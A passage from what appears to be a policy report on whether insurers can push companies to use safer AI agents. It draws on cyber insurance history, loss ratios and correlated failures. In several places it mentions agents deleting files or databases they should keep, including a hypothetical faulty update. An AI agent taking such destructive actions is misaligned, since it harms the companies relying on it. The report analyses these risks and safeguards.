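Schwarcz and Wolff say insurance mostly didn't make policyholders more careful. Insurers sent customers long questionnaires, but most based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore had little reason to expect a lower premium. The questionnaires also missed important details. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have old accounts without it.

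Insurers often check customers' answers only after a claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this because investigating the few customers who claim is much cheaper than investigating everyone, and the threat of losing cover encourages honesty. The security blog Shostack + Friends suggests, more cynically, that competing insurers ask vague questions to make a sale, then look for errors when they would have to pay. If nobody at a company had realized that an agent's permission setting was wrong, a check after the accident would come too late to correct it.

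#### Multi-factor login

Cyber insurers eventually agreed on some minimum requirements, and multi-factor login is the best known. Many required it only after heavy losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Trout and colleagues blame the delay on the soft market (a period of low premiums and loose terms) that came before. They think that if reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum standards earlier, multi-factor login would have spread sooner and ransomware losses would have risen less in 2020 and 2021.

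This is evidence that insurers can get companies to adopt an unpopular safeguard. Like an approval prompt, a second login step interrupts people many times for each attack it stops. But it usually blocks a thief with a stolen password even when the real user is inattentive, while an approval prompt fails if the user clicks "yes" without reading. Requiring a sandbox or an automated permission check would be more like requiring a second login step.

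#### What loss ratios show

Trout defends cyber insurers by pointing to their loss ratios, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. A typical target is 40% to 60%. In 2017 the industry's ratio was only 32.4%, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers about $3 billion. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% of the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies paid out more than they collected. Even the worst-hit insurers rarely had loss ratios above 130%, and they usually recovered within two years.

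These figures suggest that insurers charged enough, but they don't show that customers became safer. An insurer with a 70% loss ratio can reduce it to 35% by halving its claims or by doubling its prices. The gap between the best and worst insurers is no better a measure of caution. An insurer might do well because it improved its customers' security, because it picked customers who were already secure, or because it was lucky. For an insurer that collects $10 million in premiums, a single $8 million claim adds 80 percentage points to the loss ratio.

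Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices. Trout treats this mainly as a side effect of the COVID-19 pandemic that hardly anyone foresaw, and notes that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to earlier levels. Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, and see it as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. If the rise began in 2019, the pandemic can't have started it, though it may have made the rise worse.

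The return to normal is more encouraging. If prices and loss ratios have both fallen back, insurers must be paying less in claims per policy than at the peak. Multi-factor login may be one reason, but insurers also added exclusions and lowered coverage limits, which reduce claims without preventing attacks.

#### Who bears the rest of the loss

Cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses from an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. The company bears the other 72%, far more than the 20% in this report's first example. At that share, a prompt that catches 60% of harmful actions would save the company 86 cents on average, more than the 50 cents it costs. If it caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it would save 20 cents. Moral hazard may therefore be a smaller problem than the example suggested, if companies know how much of a loss they would bear.

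But a low share also gives the insurer less reason to prevent losses. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. If they pass on claims in the same proportion, the insurer that deals with the customer pays about 14 cents of each dollar lost in a breach. A $1 safeguard would have to prevent about $7 of losses for that insurer to break even on paying for it.

#### Secrecy and criminals

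Liability insurers can save money by winning lawsuits as well as by preventing harm. Trout acknowledges that some cyber insurers have helped customers hire lawyers who hide damaging information. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting details of an incident in case the victims' lawyers obtain them. These practices make it harder to learn which precautions work. Major insurers set up a joint data-sharing company only in 2021, and Congress passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, two decades after California passed its own reporting law.

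Insuring against ransomware also creates moral hazard among criminals, who may attack more often if they expect insurers to pay. *Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) argues that deductibles and required precautions are poorly suited to this kind of problem. This is less of a problem with agents, because many of their costliest mistakes, such as the PocketOS deletion, involve no criminal.

### The dispute over AI insurance

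Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to base AI insurance prices on a company's size and industry, as they did for cyber insurance. Insurers have little data on AI losses, the data goes out of date quickly, and few insurers employ people who can judge whether a system is safe. Pricing this way may keep insurers solvent but won't reward safer companies. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and reports of harm. They restated their case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), shortly after California passed a law that makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards.

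Trout replied in a post for the Institute for Law & AI and at greater length in the 2025 paper. Trout concedes that insurers will struggle to price the risk of each company's technology, but argues that they can still refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards, as they did with multi-factor login. Even crude premiums could help by charging companies more if they use more AI, which might discourage some reckless growth. Trout also doubts that government agencies would understand the technology any better, because most of the experts work for AI companies.

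Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so benefits if people believe that it works. AIUC didn't fund the 2025 paper, which is less favorable to ordinary AI insurance than one might expect. In it, Trout considers a law that would make many developers and deployers buy liability insurance for a wide range of harms, with limits of around $100 million. Trout predicts that insurers would mostly wait for claims, and that the law would do little, if anything, to improve welfare. Trout prefers a version that would apply only to a few leading developers, require at least $2 billion in coverage for specific catastrophes, and stop developers from using their own captive insurers.

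The two sides therefore expect much the same result for a retailer with a refund agent. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful in their 2026 report, but only if insurers share data, agree on standards and test agents regularly. They say good results are achievable but won't happen by default, which they blame on competition. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept most of that and still doubt that insurers will cooperate any sooner than they did on cyber risk.

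### Which conditions agents meet

The earlier cases suggest four conditions that help insurers reduce losses, though an industry may not need all of them.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Cyber | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers can observe safeguards | Yes, by inspecting plants | Partly | Yes for settings, no for people's attention |
| Insurers have claims data | Very little at first | Incomplete | Very little |
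| Losses are independent | Mostly | No | No |
| The technology is stable | Yes | No | No |

The main advantage of agents for insurers is that some of their safeguards are easy to observe. An insurer can check whether a company has forbidden bypass mode much more easily than it can judge the security of a whole computer network, and it could require the company to send proof automatically. These checks would miss agents on personal accounts, and they wouldn't show whether anyone reads the approval prompts.

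Nuclear insurers managed without much claims data, but they could send engineers to inspect a small number of similar plants. Agents are far more varied, and their failures can go unnoticed because a wrong answer may look exactly like a right one. However, Trout and colleagues point out that insurers could share much of the data on agents' errors more safely than data on cyberattacks, since a criminal could do little with an agent's rate of invented answers.

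Even with better data, people could credit insurers with improvements they didn't cause. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025, AI incidents doubled each year while usage grew about four and a half times a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80%, before insurers had done much about AI. They warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions. But if the trend is real and continues, an insurer that introduced new requirements in 2027 could see its customers' incident rate fall sharply even if the requirements had no effect.

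The speed of change is a harder problem. By one measure that Trout and colleagues cite, the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. An insurer that priced a coding agent for ten-minute repairs could end up covering work that takes over an hour, with more chances to do damage before anyone looks. Fast development also helps, because a vendor can fix a fault in an agent within months, while a safer car design takes years to reach the road. Insurers would need to learn at a similar pace, which they didn't do with cyber risk.

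### When one fault hits many policyholders

Insurance works best when customers have their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of having to pay more than $20 million in any given year is below 0.2%, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

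Now suppose that 270 of those companies use the same model, and an update makes it delete files it should keep. If each loses $1 million, the insurer owes $270 million, as much as it expected to pay in 27 years. Selling more policies wouldn't help if new customers chose the same model in the same proportion. Most agents run on models from the same three developers, so this example may be realistic.

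When an update gives many companies' agents the same fault, their losses can still differ. Companies with sandboxes and separate backups might lose an afternoon's work, while others lose their databases. An insurer that required such measures could therefore reduce even a correlated loss. Automated permission checks are less dependable, because the vendor may run them on a model with the same fault as the agent. A human approver wouldn't share the fault, but if the update affected thousands of companies at once, many of them would have approvers who had stopped reading the requests.

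Insurers can also protect themselves by excluding model failures or setting low coverage limits, as many did with the largest cyber risks. That keeps the insurer solvent but leaves companies to bear the losses they can least afford. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Afroze puts the damage at $10 billion, and Trout cites estimates of insured losses between $400 million and $1.5 billion, so insurance covered at most 15%.

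Trout and colleagues think private insurers could provide limited cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. Cyber insurers worldwide collect only about $16 billion a year, so a $50 billion claim would use up more than three years of their premiums. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks cost the US roughly $150 billion. Insurers then withdrew from terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) warns that new AI models are already weakening an assumption behind cyber insurance, that losses are possible but not inevitable.

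Afroze proposes that companies in each industry pool their AI risks, as shipowners have pooled their own risks since 1855. Their mutual clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share claims above $10 million among themselves. The clubs have arrangements to pay up to about $9 billion for a single disaster, which is less than a fifth of $50 billion.

Afroze suggests that mutual clubs avoid moral hazard because every member pays for a large loss. But in a club of 1,000 equal members, each would bear only a thousandth of the cost of its own mistake, so sharing losses wouldn't be enough to make members careful. The clubs do that by setting safety requirements, and they can raise a careless member's fees or refuse to cover it. A club of companies that all disliked approval prompts might not require them, although its members would have good reason to insist on backups.

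For anything larger, governments would have to provide most of the money. Trout warns that a badly designed government guarantee would create severe moral hazard of its own. If every company paid the same for the guarantee regardless of how it ran its agents, the government would repeat the arrangement that private insurers improved on for fuel tanks.
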